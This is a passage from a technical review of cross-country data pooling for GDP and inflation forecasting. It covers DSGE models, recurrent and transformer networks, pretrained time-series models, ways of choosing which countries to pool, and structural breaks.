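A forecaster can also combine a prior with pooling, most simply by adding the log prior to the pooled log-likelihood. The prior then has less influence than in a US-only model, because the log-likelihood grows with the amount of data and the log prior does not. Alternatively, the forecaster could estimate the model on other countries' data and use the results as the prior for the target country. Fen and Undavia tested neither approach, so their results do not show whether foreign data still help once a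 prior has ruled out implausible parameter values.

### The pooled parameters

Fen and Undavia consider the pooled parameters more reliable than the US ones. Many of them are hard to believe:

| Parameter | US data | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a firm cannot choose a new price | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Price indexation | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Wage indexation | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Interest-rate response to inflation, $r_\pi$ | 2.11 | 1.00 |
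| Interest-rate smoothing, $\rho$ | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Capital's share of production | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Persistence of productivity shocks | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| Standard deviation of price mark-up shocks | 0.18 | 0.79 |

If a firm has probability $\xi$ of being unable to choose a new price each quarter, it waits $1/(1-\xi)$ quarters on average. The US estimate implies an average wait of three quarters, as in the original Bayesian version. The pooled estimate implies about 18 quarters, or four and a half years. Smets and Wouters centred their prior on an average wait of half a year, which they considered compatible with studies of actual prices.

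Several pooled estimates also appear to have hit limits on the values the software may try. McDonald and Shalizi list a lower limit of 0.01 for both indexation parameters, a lower limit of 1 for the response to inflation, and an upper limit of 0.95 for price stickiness. The pooled estimate of price stickiness lies just inside its limit. The other three lie exactly on theirs and hardly changed each time Fen and Undavia re-estimated the model. If Fen and Undavia used McDonald and Shalizi's limits, these estimates would probably have been even more extreme without them.

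The change in price stickiness almost removes the link between firms' costs and inflation. The strength of that link is roughly proportional to $(1-\xi)^2/\xi$, which falls from 0.17 to 0.003. Mark-up shocks must then be much larger to account for inflation, and their estimated standard deviation is four times as high.

One possible cause is the shared long-run inflation rate. The pooled estimate is about 0.75% a year, although the panel includes Mexico and Colombia. If the model cannot directly represent lasting differences in inflation between countries, those differences can distort other parameters, much as a shared intercept distorts the slopes of an autoregression.

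The shared Taylor rule could cause similar distortions. In *Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models*, Forneron and Qu (2026) simulated a million observations from a small DSGE model in which the central bank responded to current inflation, then analysed them with the same model except that the central bank responded to expected inflation. With the correct rule, the Kalman filter recovered the monetary shocks almost perfectly. With the wrong one, the $R^2$ between the recovered and true shocks fell to 0.80, and shocks that should have been independent became correlated, problems that more observations would not have fixed.

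Errors in the policy rule can also affect estimates of price stickiness. In simulations by McDonald and Shalizi, estimated stickiness tended to be higher when the estimated response to inflation was lower (a correlation of −0.26) and when estimated interest-rate smoothing was higher (0.36). The pooled estimates differ from the US ones in the same directions. McDonald and Shalizi see such correlations as a reason to doubt that the model escapes the Lucas critique. But policy never changes in their simulations, so the correlations show which estimation errors occur together, not how behaviour would respond to a new policy.

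Some implausible values arise without pooling. On US data alone, maximum likelihood implies that unions wait an average of 13 quarters to choose a new wage, compared with just over three in the Bayesian version. Smets and Wouters had noticed that loosening their priors raised estimated wage stickiness further and lowered estimated price indexation further.

Some of the strange values may even improve GDP forecasts. Half of a productivity loss disappears in 11 years with a persistence of 0.984, but in almost 70 years with 0.997. A nearly permanent loss implies less catch-up growth after a recession, which would have reduced the model's excessive forecasts after 2009.

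Better forecasts therefore do not show that the model's structure is correct. A model in which firms wait four and a half years to choose a new price can still be used to predict GDP, but it is unsuitable for a central bank that wants to know how an interest-rate rise would affect inflation, because the answer depends directly on how long firms wait.

### Simulated data and swapped labels

McDonald and Shalizi tested how much data the model would need if it described the economy exactly. They estimated it on US data from 1956 onwards and used the resulting parameters to simulate economies. Then they re-estimated it on 25 to 275 years of simulated data and forecast the next 1,000 quarters. They repeated the exercise 100 times and started each search for the parameters at their true values, which favored the method.

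Forecast errors fell until the model had about 400 quarters of data, then levelled off slightly above those from the true parameters. Many parameter estimates did not converge to the true values. The estimate of the labour-supply parameter stayed far too low, and the data contained almost no information about wage indexation. McDonald and Shalizi conclude that reliable estimates would require at least thousands of years of data from an unchanging economy.

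Real countries are a much less favourable setting for pooling, since they differ from one another and share many shocks. The simulations suggest that pooling could still improve forecasts by increasing the data available from 200 quarters to the equivalent of 400. Data beyond that would improve forecasts little, even if all countries had identical parameters, and many of the parameters would remain poorly estimated.

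For their second test, McDonald and Shalizi gave the model real US data under the wrong labels. In one version, output growth was labeled as inflation and wage growth as output growth. Seven series can be mislabeled in 5,039 ways, and for each one they estimated the model on 200 quarters of data and tested it on the next 51.

| Measure of performance | Share of mislabelled versions that beat the correct one |
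|---|---|
| Average proportional change in MSFE | 38% |
| Average MSFE relative to each series' variance | 51% |
| Likelihood in the test period | 8% |
| Likelihood in the estimation period, including the prior | 0% |

By the second measure, mislabelling the data was about as likely to improve the forecasts as to worsen them. The likelihood results are less damaging, because the correct labels usually give a higher likelihood. Likelihood also depends on whether the model gets the size of its errors and the relations between series right.

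The test period also affects the results because it includes the 2008–09 recession and the slow recovery, when the correctly labelled model kept overpredicting growth. Some mislabelled versions may have done better only because they forecast lower growth. Forneron and Qu found different evidence against the model. In their test on US data, it failed to reproduce the volatility and persistence of consumption.

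The correctly labelled model had an MSFE of 2.32 for output growth, while three of the best versions with swapped labels had MSFEs between 0.33 and 0.42, so their RMSEs were about 60% lower. These three were picked from thousands, so their results are partly due to chance. Even so, if a model with meaningless labels can improve GDP forecasts that much, a 25% improvement from pooling is weak evidence that 27 countries share the same economic structure.

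## Neural networks trained on many countries

A DSGE model uses economic theory to restrict how variables can move together. A neural network has hardly any such restrictions and can approximate almost any relation between past and future, but one country's GDP record is far too short to determine which one holds. Fen and Undavia's recurrent network has about 17,000 coefficients, or 80 for each of the 211 US quarters available for training. Pooling data across countries reduced this to between six and seven per observation and cut the network's average error in forecasting US growth by 23%.

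### Gates, state and a direct link

A recurrent network stores what it has learned from earlier quarters in a list of numbers called the state. In the simplest design, it multiplies the state by the same matrix every quarter and adds the new data. If the state were a single number, a factor of 1.1 would magnify an old shock 45-fold over ten years, and a factor of 0.9 would shrink it to 1.5% of its size. Fen and Undavia use a gated recurrent unit, in which the factor can change every quarter:

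$$z_t = \sigma(U_z x_t + W_z h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(U_r x_t + W_r h_{t-1})$$

$$s_t = \tanh\big(U_s x_t + W_s (r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big), \qquad h_t = (1-z_t)\odot s_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ holds the inputs, $h_t$ is the state, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element. The gates $z_t$ and $r_t$ are outputs of the function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, so they lie between 0 and 1. When $z_t$ is close to 1, the state hardly changes. When it is close to 0, the network replaces the state with $s_t$, which combines the latest data with as much of the old state as $r_t$ lets through. The tanh function keeps $s_t$ between −1 and 1, so the state cannot grow without bound.

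Suppose one number in the state rises during expansions. If $z_t$ stayed at 0.95 during ordinary growth, two-thirds of that number's value would remain after two years. If a sharp fall in GDP pushed $z_t$ down to 0.1, nine-tenths would be lost in one quarter. A VAR has fixed coefficients, so the rate at which the effect of past data fades cannot change with economic conditions.

The network also has a direct link from its inputs to its forecasts. In simplified form, the forecast for $k$ quarters ahead is

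$$\hat y_{t+k} = c_k + a_k'x_t + b_k'g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the output of the recurrent part. If every element of $b_k$ is zero, what remains is a linear regression on the latest values, which is the VAR(1). The forecaster can start training from the VAR(1)'s coefficients, so that the network only has to learn departures from it.

A network that includes the VAR(1) as a special case can always fit the training data at least as well as the VAR(1). When trained only on US data, it still forecast worse, which Fen and Undavia attribute to overfitting. Adding data from other countries helps because a pattern that arose by chance in US history will usually be missing elsewhere, so learning it no longer improves the fit much. This helps less when countries share recessions, because the same chance pattern can then appear in many of them at once.

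Even the pooled data cannot determine 17,000 coefficients by themselves. The result also depends on where training starts and when it stops. Training moves the coefficients in small steps towards a better fit. For one coefficient on a standardised predictor in a linear model, $m$ steps of size $\lambda$ lead from a starting value $\beta^{(0)}$ to

$$\beta^{(m)} = (1-\lambda)^m\beta^{(0)} + \big[1-(1-\lambda)^m\big]\hat\beta$$

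where $\hat\beta$ is the least-squares estimate. With $\lambda = 0.01$, 100 steps put a weight of 0.63 on the data and 0.37 on the starting value. Stopping early is therefore a form of shrinkage, much like empirical Bayes, and a network that starts from a VAR(1) shrinks towards it.

Networks that start from different random values end up with different coefficients. Fen and Undavia trained theirs 100 times, and the RMSE had a standard deviation of only about 0.06 points across runs. Another type of recurrent network did almost as well. Choosing the run with the lowest validation error worked badly in their test on quarters without a recession. That run's forecasts for two quarters ahead had an RMSE of 2.3, compared with 1.7 for the average forecast of all runs. The validation data contain only about two dozen US quarters, too few to show whether a network's low error is due to chance.

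### Letting the network treat countries differently

Adding GDP per capita as an input did not improve the network's accuracy. Fen and Undavia conclude from this that countries are more similar than different and that the extra input mainly adds a risk of overfitting.

The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. GDP per capita cannot distinguish between two equally rich countries with different dynamics, and a panel of about 50 countries provides little information about how dynamics vary with income. Fen and Undavia also scored the network only on US growth, so they would have missed any benefit for poorer countries.

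A more direct approach is to give the network an indicator for each country, which equals 1 for that country and 0 for all others. In a linear regression, such indicators only give countries their own intercepts. In a network they can change slopes as well. Many networks consist of units that output $\max(0, a)$, where $a$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a predictor $x$ lies between −3 and 3, and $D$ is the indicator for France. The unit

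$$\max(0,\; x + 3 - 6D)$$

rises one for one with $x$ in every other country but stays at zero in France. By combining many such units, the network can learn a French slope where French data clearly call for one and share the rest. How far it pools then depends on the training procedure, because the forecaster does not set a weight as in empirical Bayes.

Woloszko (2024), in *Nowcasting with panels and alternative data*, uses this idea in the OECD Weekly Tracker, which estimates GDP growth from Google searches. An earlier version, *Tracking Activity in Real Time with Google Trends* (2020), gives the details. The predictors are changes in search volume for 215 categories and 33 topics, such as bankruptcies, mortgages and luggage. Each country has only 61 quarters of data for these 248 variables, but pooling 46 countries gives 2,806 observations.

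Country differences matter partly because the same variable can measure different things in different countries. In Canada, the search topic "unemployment benefits" consists mostly of French keywords, so it mainly reflects Quebec. Woloszko left out China and Saudi Arabia because the relation between searches and economic activity seemed too different there.

The network learns to predict year-on-year GDP growth from quarterly search data. Woloszko then feeds it weekly search data, assuming that the relation between searches and growth is the same at both frequencies. There are no official weekly GDP figures to check the weekly estimates against, so he tested the quarterly ones. The table shows their RMSE divided by that of an AR(4), so values below 1 mean the network was more accurate.

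| Country | 2006–20 | Financial crisis | First half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Germany | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| France | 0.89 | 1.38 | 0.78 |
| Korea | 1.21 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Russia | 1.34 | 1.28 | 6.73 |
| Median country | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

In the median country, the network's RMSE was 17% lower over the whole period, 8% lower in the financial crisis and 41% lower in 2020. Its RMSE was higher over the whole period in 11 of the 43 countries with published results. In the second quarter of 2020, the network predicted 60% of the fall in GDP on average and got the direction right everywhere except Korea.

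The large advantage in 2020 probably comes more from the search data than from pooling. Searches reacted to lockdowns within days, whereas the AR(4) used only past growth. Woloszko did not compare the network with separate models for each country, so his figures do not measure how much pooling contributed. But pooling made the test possible, since at the start of 2008 each country had only about 12 quarters of data for the 248 variables.

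Once standard indicators were published, models that used them were on average at least as accurate as the tracker, so the tracker's main benefit was earlier estimates. The OECD's *Weekly Tracker of GDP Growth* page describes the tracker as one of several inputs to the organisation's forecasts.

### The same network with and without pooling

*Forecasting with Deep Pooled Panel Neural Networks* (Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and colleagues, 2026) compares one network trained on all G7 countries with the same kind of network trained separately on each, a comparison that is missing for the tracker. It also includes a linear panel VAR and an AR(1) for each country. Its main application is predicting new COVID-19 cases from earlier cases, deaths, tests, vaccinations and similar data.

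The table shows RMSEs relative to the AR(1), averaged over the seven countries, for forecasts from February 2021 to December 2022.

| Model | 7 days ahead | 14 days | 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled network | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Own-country networks | 2.81 | 1.36 | 0.82 |
| Linear panel VAR | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

At the seven-day horizon, the own-country networks had almost three times the error of an AR(1), while the pooled network was more accurate than the AR(1) in every country. As with Fen and Undavia's network, pooling made an unusable model competitive. The pooled network was only slightly more accurate than the linear panel VAR at seven days, and it was less accurate for Germany and Japan. At longer horizons it was far more accurate than the VAR.

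Neural networks trained on many countries suit epidemics unusually well. Infections grow and shrink exponentially, so linear models fit them poorly. Daily data provide hundreds of observations per country within two years. Waves also reach countries at different times, so a network trained on a wave in Italy can detect the start of one in Japan. Recessions often hit many countries in the same quarter, so a network can learn less from other countries' recessions before it has to forecast one.

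The second application, forecasting quarterly consumer-price inflation, is more like forecasting GDP. In the six countries other than Japan, the pooled network's RMSE one quarter ahead averaged 0.48 times that of the AR(1), compared with 0.59 times for networks trained on each country's own data. Across all horizons, pooling lowered the error in 19 of 24 cases in these countries, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

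In Japan, pooling raised the ratio from 0.87 to 1.08 one quarter ahead and from 0.83 to 1.24 two years ahead. After the pandemic, inflation rose less in Japan than elsewhere, and the pooled network overpredicted it. When Chronopoulos and colleagues ended the test before that surge, pooling gave the best forecasts for Japan too. Pooling can therefore improve a country's forecasts for years and then make them much worse when the country escapes a shock that hits the rest of the panel.

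The inflation results need replication because they are surprisingly strong. Two years ahead, the pooled network's error was still only about half the AR(1)'s in the other six countries, even though the test period includes the 2021–22 inflation surge, which surprised most forecasters.

Chronopoulos and colleagues did not test GDP growth, which is less persistent than either infections or inflation. Their network subtracts each country's average from the outcome but otherwise shares everything. They suggest adding a country-specific part in future work:

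$$E(y_{it}\mid x_{it}) = g(x_{it}) + g_i(x_{it})$$

This would be partial pooling for networks, with a penalty on $g_i$ to keep countries close to the common function $g$.

### Pooling with unrelated series

Pretrained time-series models extend pooling beyond other countries' GDP to other kinds of data. Developers train a large network on series such as electricity use, web traffic and retail sales. A forecaster then enters a country's past growth and gets a forecast without estimating any coefficients. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting.

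All series share one set of coefficients, as in full pooling. But the network reads a long stretch of each series, so it can judge how persistent that series is. Suppose every training series follows an AR(1) around zero, with a slope $\beta_i$ that varies from one series to the next. A network that minimises squared error over enough of them approaches the forecast

$$E(y_{T+1}\mid y_1,\dots,y_T) = E(\beta_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_T)\,y_T$$

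The expected slope is close to the empirical Bayes estimate, with the training series in place of other countries. With a spread of 0.2 and 50 observations, the weight on the series' own slope is roughly two-thirds. A network with fully shared coefficients can therefore produce partially pooled forecasts, while an AR(2) cannot because its forecast uses only the last two values.

The training data now determine the average slope and the spread. If those data are mostly electricity demand and web traffic, the network's forecasts may reflect patterns that GDP growth does not have. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) points out that economic and financial series make up only a small fraction of the data used to train general-purpose models.

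*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested three time series foundation models on New Zealand's GDP without any tuning. The models forecast year-on-year growth one quarter ahead, using data from 1999 to 2024. The table shows their average absolute error in percentage points.

| Model | Average absolute error |
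|---|---|
| Latest growth rate continues | 1.44 |
| ARIMA, an extension of the autoregression | 1.49 |
| TimeGPT | 1.49 |
| Chronos, three sizes | 1.22 to 1.38 |
| Moirai, three sizes | 0.48 to 0.56 |

TimeGPT did no better than the simple rules, and the gains from Chronos were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Moirai, from the software company Salesforce, cut the error by almost two-thirds. In a separate test on quarterly growth from 2009 to 2019, Moirai had an RMSE of 0.27, compared with 0.49 and 0.63 for two models that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand used. Those models draw on hundreds of indicators, while Moirai used only past GDP.

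Moirai's lead is suspiciously large. Lockdowns could not be predicted from past GDP, yet the mid-sized version's error in 2020–22 was about a third of the error from assuming that growth would stay unchanged. Some of this lead could be legitimate, since a slump predictably affects year-on-year growth four quarters later, but ARIMA can use that pattern too.

### When the training data contain the answers

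Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the New Zealand series. A model that has seen the outcomes can appear to forecast them. A few crisis quarters decide most tests of GDP forecasts, so a model could win by memorising only those quarters. Memorisation may not fully explain Moirai's lead, which persisted in 2023–24, a period that falls partly after the model was published. A flaw in the test set-up could also produce this persistent lead.

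Even after the target series is removed, the training data can contain information about the test period. Australian GDP and world trade for 2009, for example, contain information about New Zealand in 2009. Fen and Undavia avoided this by ending every country's training data in 2008, before their test began. Only the developers of a pretrained model can change where its training data end.

Carriero and colleagues add that even if training stops before the test period, the data usually include revisions that nobody had at the time. Their model, MACROCAST, avoids both problems. They first train a network with one million coefficients on about ten million artificial series, made from trends, cycles, sudden jumps and other patterns. They then adapt it to each data vintage using panels they generate from that vintage, mostly with Bayesian VARs, factor models and autoregressions.

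On monthly US series, MACROCAST beat an AR(1) in about 80% of combinations of series and horizon. It also beat Chronos-2, a model more than a hundred times its size, in most comparisons. Training on real data from unrelated fields may therefore add little beyond what artificial series provide. The test did not cover GDP, which is quarterly, and MACROCAST uses no data from other countries.

Adapting large models to economic data has been less successful. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guerron-Quintana and co-authors in which training Chronos-2 further on a short macroeconomic sample made most of its forecasts worse. A few hundred observations are too few to reliably adjust the model's 120 million coefficients.

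Data from many countries could ease that shortage. The Bank for International Settlements tried this by training Moirai further on its own international economic data to produce BISTRO. *Conditional Neural SDEs for Financial Time-Series Generation* (2026) lists inflation, interest rates, national accounts and labour-market data among the training data. According to Carriero and colleagues, BISTRO correctly forecast that the 2021 inflation surge would last, but one episode is little evidence, and information from after the forecast date may have leaked into its training.

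### Simulated economies instead of foreign ones

In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib, Tan and Zhang (2026) replace foreign data with simulations from a version of the Smets–Wouters model. They estimate this model on 50 US quarters from 1947 to 1959, draw 10,000 plausible sets of parameters and simulate 1,000 quarters from each. They train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on these ten million simulated quarters and 231 real ones. The transformer has about 52,000 coefficients.

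If Chib and colleagues simply stacked the data, the real quarters would hardly count. Each training step therefore uses 10% real and 90% simulated data, which minimises

$$0.1\,E_{\text{real}}[-\log p] + 0.9\,E_{\text{simulated}}[-\log p]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. One real quarter then counts about 4,800 times as much as a simulated one. The same weighting would work with a panel of real countries, where a forecaster could give the target country more influence than its share of the observations.

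The network predicts which of ten ranges each variable will fall into next quarter. Over 31 test quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025, it chose the right range for the interest rate 71% of the time, compared with 48% for a VAR(4). For output growth, it was right in four quarters and the VAR in two, while random guessing would average three. The average log probability assigned to the actual growth range was −2.28 for the network, −2.30 for guessing and −3.40 for the VAR. The network beat the VAR mainly by avoiding confident mistakes, and its growth forecasts were barely better than guessing.

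With 90% real data instead of 10%, the log score for output growth fell to −2.33, slightly worse than guessing. The simulations therefore seem to limit overfitting, as foreign data do. They also avoid a weakness of real panels, because simulated economies do not share recessions unless the economist builds them in. But all 10,000 economies use the same equations, so simulating more of them cannot correct an error in the equations. Data from real countries can include what the equations miss, such as how growth behaves after a banking crisis.

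## Choosing which countries and years to pool

Most studies of pooling use every country with enough data. In Babii and colleagues' euro-area nowcasts for 2016–19, however, a panel of the four largest economies had less than half the error of a panel of all 19. A forecaster cannot try every panel, since 100 candidate countries can form more than $10^{30}$ sets. The IMF working paper *The More the Merrier?* (Bolhuis and Rayner, 2020) cuts the search to about 100 trials in each of two steps.

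### Ranking countries, then adding them

Bolhuis and Rayner first train a separate model on each country to predict that country's growth. They give each model the target country's data and measure its errors. If the model trained on Mexico predicts Turkish growth well, Mexico ranks high for Turkey. They then start with the target country alone and add the others in order of rank, training a new model on each larger pool. They keep the pool whose model has the lowest error on data held out of training.

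Their model is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. A tree groups past quarters by yes-or-no questions, such as whether share prices rose, and its forecast is the average growth in the past quarters that have the same answers as the quarter being forecast. Each tree uses only a random sample of quarters and a random selection of predictors at each split, so the trees make different errors.

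Bolhuis and Rayner nowcast quarterly growth in nine countries, using data from up to 102 countries from 1987 to 2018. The table shows which pool size, counting the target country, had the lowest error in 2012–18.

| Target country | Best pool size | Closest other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | about 20 | Singapore, Mexico, Malaysia |
| Austria | 20 to 60 | Belgium, France, Switzerland |
| Canada | 20 to 60 | United States, France, Denmark |
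| Costa Rica | 20 to 60 | Japan, Nicaragua, Guatemala |
| El Salvador | 20 to 60 | Brazil, Morocco, Mexico |
| Germany | 20 to 60 | Japan, Netherlands, France |
| Mexico | 20 to 60 | Germany, Japan, Canada |
| Lithuania | 5 to 10 | Finland, Estonia, Bulgaria |
| Iceland | 1 | Lithuania, Croatia, Finland |

For Turkey, the best pool had an RMSE about 15% lower than the model using only Turkish data, and adding more countries raised the error again. Across the countries that gained from pooling, the best pool's error was 10 to 20% lower than that of the own-country model or the full panel. Forecasts for Austria and Germany were worse with very large pools than with their own data alone. For Iceland, every pool did worse than Icelandic data alone. Bolhuis and Rayner attribute this to the country's unusual economy, which relies on fish and aluminium exports.

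### What the ranking measures

Some of the rankings are what an economist would expect, such as the United States coming first for Canada. Others are odd, such as Germany ranking above the United States for Mexico. Japan is among the 24 closest countries for all nine targets, while China and Ivory Coast are among the 25 most distant for all nine. The ranking therefore seems to partly measure how useful a country's data are for forecasting in general.

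One reason is that a model trained on a short record has noisy coefficients. If the model in the earlier example, with standardised predictors and a shock variance of 1, has ten coefficients, training it on 30 quarters from a country with the same coefficients as the target would add 10/30, or 0.33, to the mean squared error. Training it on 120 quarters from another country would add only 0.08 through noise, so that country could differ from the target by 0.16 on every coefficient and the two countries would still rank equally. But the country with the short record would be the better one to add to a large pool, because noise averages out there and differences in coefficients do not.

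Random forests cannot predict growth outside the range in their training data. A forest trained on China's fast growth will tend to predict too much growth for Germany, even if both economies respond to shocks the same way. A linear model with country intercepts would not have this problem.

The rankings are also asymmetric. Lithuania is the closest country to Iceland, but Iceland is only 15th closest to Lithuania. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (2025) mentions a different approach that assumes countries fall into hidden groups, with equal slopes within each group. Group membership is mutual by definition, and a forecaster could estimate the groups from all countries at once instead of building a new pool for each target country.

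### Choosing the pool on the test data

Bolhuis and Rayner describe choosing the pool size with the lowest error on a single held-out period, and the errors they report appear to come from that same period. Their published rankings use data up to 2017, so most of the test years probably influenced the order of the countries too.

Choosing the best pool for each country and measuring its gains over the same period makes the gains look larger than a forecaster could have achieved at the time. The candidate pools include the target country alone and the full panel, so the best pool can never do worse than either in that period. Most countries are therefore almost guaranteed to show some apparent gain.

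Suppose six pool sizes, including the target country alone, are equally accurate, and their forecast errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95 between any two. Over 28 quarters, the best performer would on average appear about 5% more accurate than the own-country model by luck alone. With a correlation of 0.9, it would appear 7% more accurate. The reported gains of 10 to 20% are larger, so they are probably not all luck, but the true gains could be much smaller.

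The smoothness of the U-shaped error curves is weak evidence of a real pattern, because pools of 30 and 31 countries share nearly all their data. Their errors would be similar even if the whole curve were due to chance. A cleaner test would be to choose the pool using data up to 2011 and measure its forecast errors on 2012–18.

There was no global recession in 2012–18, and a pool chosen during an expansion may be too small for the next crisis, as the four-country euro-area panel was. Bolhuis and Rayner also did not compare their pools with an average of the own-country and full-panel forecasts, which can be calculated without ranking countries.

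### Forecasting the United States without US data

Fen and Undavia removed the target country from the panel. They estimated their models on 2,370 observations from other countries, then applied the coefficients to the latest US figures to forecast US growth.

For the AR(2) and VAR(1), these foreign coefficients kept an average of 79% of the full panel's improvement over US data alone, excluding the AR(2) at one quarter, where pooling had not helped. The differences between the two pooled versions were not statistically significant, which was expected because the US supplies only 8% of the full panel. The better evidence is that forecasts based only on foreign data were mostly more accurate than those based on a long run of US data.

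The DSGE model did even better without US data. The table shows RMSEs for US growth from four versions, all estimated by maximum likelihood.

| Quarters ahead | US only | Full panel | Panel without US | Full panel since 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 3.05 | 2.59 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 4.36 | 3.28 | 2.75 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 4.49 | 3.28 | 2.89 | 3.22 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 3.22 | 3.04 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 4.20 | 3.16 | 3.18 | 3.28 |

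Fen and Undavia report that removing the US gives an average improvement of 9%. Most of the improvement comes at the first three horizons, and there is none at five quarters. Their significance tests compare each version with the US-only model, so they do not show whether the 9% is more than chance.

They attribute this to economies changing more over time than they differ from one another. On this view, the US economy of 2020 is more like the French economy of 2020 than the US economy of 1970. The US is the only country in the DSGE panel with much data from before 2000, so removing it also removes most of the old observations.

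### Dropping the years before 1995

Fen and Undavia tested this by keeping all the countries but starting the data in 1995. The US lost 140 to 190 quarters, Japan and New Zealand lost 15 to 60 each, and no other country lost any.

Old US data don't seem to be the whole problem. The panel that drops only the old US quarters had an average RMSE 8% higher than the panel without the US, even though the recent US quarters it keeps should be the most relevant data. Its average RMSE was only about 2% lower than the full panel's, and it did slightly worse than the full panel at four and five quarters.

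Dropping the early years therefore produced only about a quarter of the improvement that came from dropping the US. The rest came from removing recent US data and restoring the early Japanese and New Zealand data, and neither change should help if Fen and Undavia are right. They call the results inconclusive and accept that the panel without the US may have done better partly by chance.

Removing the US also changes the mix of countries, which could improve the forecasts for reasons unrelated to how the US economy works. The full-panel forecasts for one quarter ahead were too high by 1.75 points on average. Reducing this bias to 0.7 points, with no other change, would lower the RMSE from 3.05 to 2.59, which is the RMSE without the US. A different mix of countries could reduce the bias this much just by lowering the model's estimate of long-run growth.

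In the post-1995 run, discarding well over a hundred quarters of the target country's own history did no clear harm. Contrary to a common assumption, those quarters were adding little to the pooled model. This does not show that French data are a good substitute for them.

### The same test for every country

Fen and Undavia also forecast each country using coefficients estimated on data from all the other countries. The table shows RMSEs calculated from their results and averaged over countries and the five horizons.

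| Model | Own country only | All countries | All except the target | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(2) | 5.44 | 5.07 | 5.26 | 49% |
| VAR(1) | 5.20 | 5.00 | 5.09 | 57% |
| VAR(4) | 7.97 | 4.97 | 5.00 | 99% |

The VAR(4)'s 99% means little because the own-country VAR(4) has too many lags to be a fair benchmark. The VAR(4) estimated on other countries' data has an RMSE about 4% lower than the own-country VAR(1), and including the target country's data hardly changes this. On average, therefore, other countries' data can replace a country's own, which is useful for countries whose GDP series has only just begun.

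The two smaller models lost about half their gain when the target country's data were left out. Most countries in the panel have short, recent records, so this removes relevant data rather than outdated data. The loss fits the idea that the US results depend on the age of US data, but it also suggests that countries differ enough for their own recent data to matter.

The loss is surprisingly large, since the average country supplies only about 2% of the panel. Volatile economies may explain it, because leaving one out can change the pooled coefficients considerably, and their large errors dominate an average of RMSEs. Results for individual countries would show whether they do, but Fen and Undavia report only the averages.

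### Old quarters or foreign quarters

Old data from the target country involve the same trade-off as foreign data. They reduce estimation error but describe a somewhat different economy. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derive the trade-off for a regression whose coefficient changed once in the past. With one standardised, normally distributed predictor and a shock variance of 1, the mean squared forecast error is

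$$\text{MSFE} = 1 + \delta^2\,\frac{v_1(v_1+2)}{v(v+2)} + \frac{1}{v-2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the coefficient, $v_1$ is the number of quarters used from before the change, and $v$ is the total number used. The formula assumes a strictly exogenous predictor, so it is only a guide for autoregressions.

Suppose there are 50 quarters since the change and 150 before it. Using all 200 beats using only the recent 50 if $\delta$ is below 0.17. The forecaster could instead use recent data from many independent countries, which adds $\omega^2$ to the error, where $\omega$ is the spread of the coefficient across countries. The table shows how much each choice adds to the MSFE.

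| Change over time $\delta$ | Spread across countries $\omega$ | 50 recent own quarters | All 200 own quarters | Many countries, recent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.040 |

Fen and Undavia's explanation corresponds to the second row, where the coefficient has changed by 0.2 over time but varies by only 0.1 across countries. In this case, foreign data clearly give better forecasts than the long own-country record. But just dropping the old quarters from that record achieves about 40% of the improvement.

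The case for dropping old US data is stronger if the economy used to be more volatile. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, notes that the volatility of several major economic series fell sharply in the mid-1980s. If shocks were twice as large before then and the predictor's variance stayed the same, adding the 150 old quarters would lower the estimation error only from about 0.020 to 0.016. The old data would then be worth using only if $\delta$ were below about 0.08.

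### How much economies change

Direct evidence on structural breaks, meaning lasting changes in a model's coefficients, is mixed. In *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, Boot and Pick (2017) ask how large a break must be before a forecaster should discard the data from before it. If the date of the break is known, the threshold is a difference of one standard deviation in the forecast, or a $\delta$ of 0.16 in the example with 200 quarters. If the date is unknown, the threshold can be up to three times as high, because a forecaster who misjudges the date either discards data from after the break or keeps data from before it.

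Boot and Pick applied their test to a large set of US macroeconomic and financial series. Breaks that mattered for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test suggested, and acting only on those breaks substantially lowered the average MSFE. A break can be real but too small to justify discarding data, as can the differences in coefficients across countries that Hoogstrate and colleagues tested for.

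Other results give more support to using recent data. *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) developed a method for choosing how many of the latest observations to use. The method tended to improve forecasts of US output growth but helped less with inflation, whose coefficients seemed to vary less. When coefficients drift smoothly, the best window grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the length of the record, so doubling the record lengthens the window by only about 59%.

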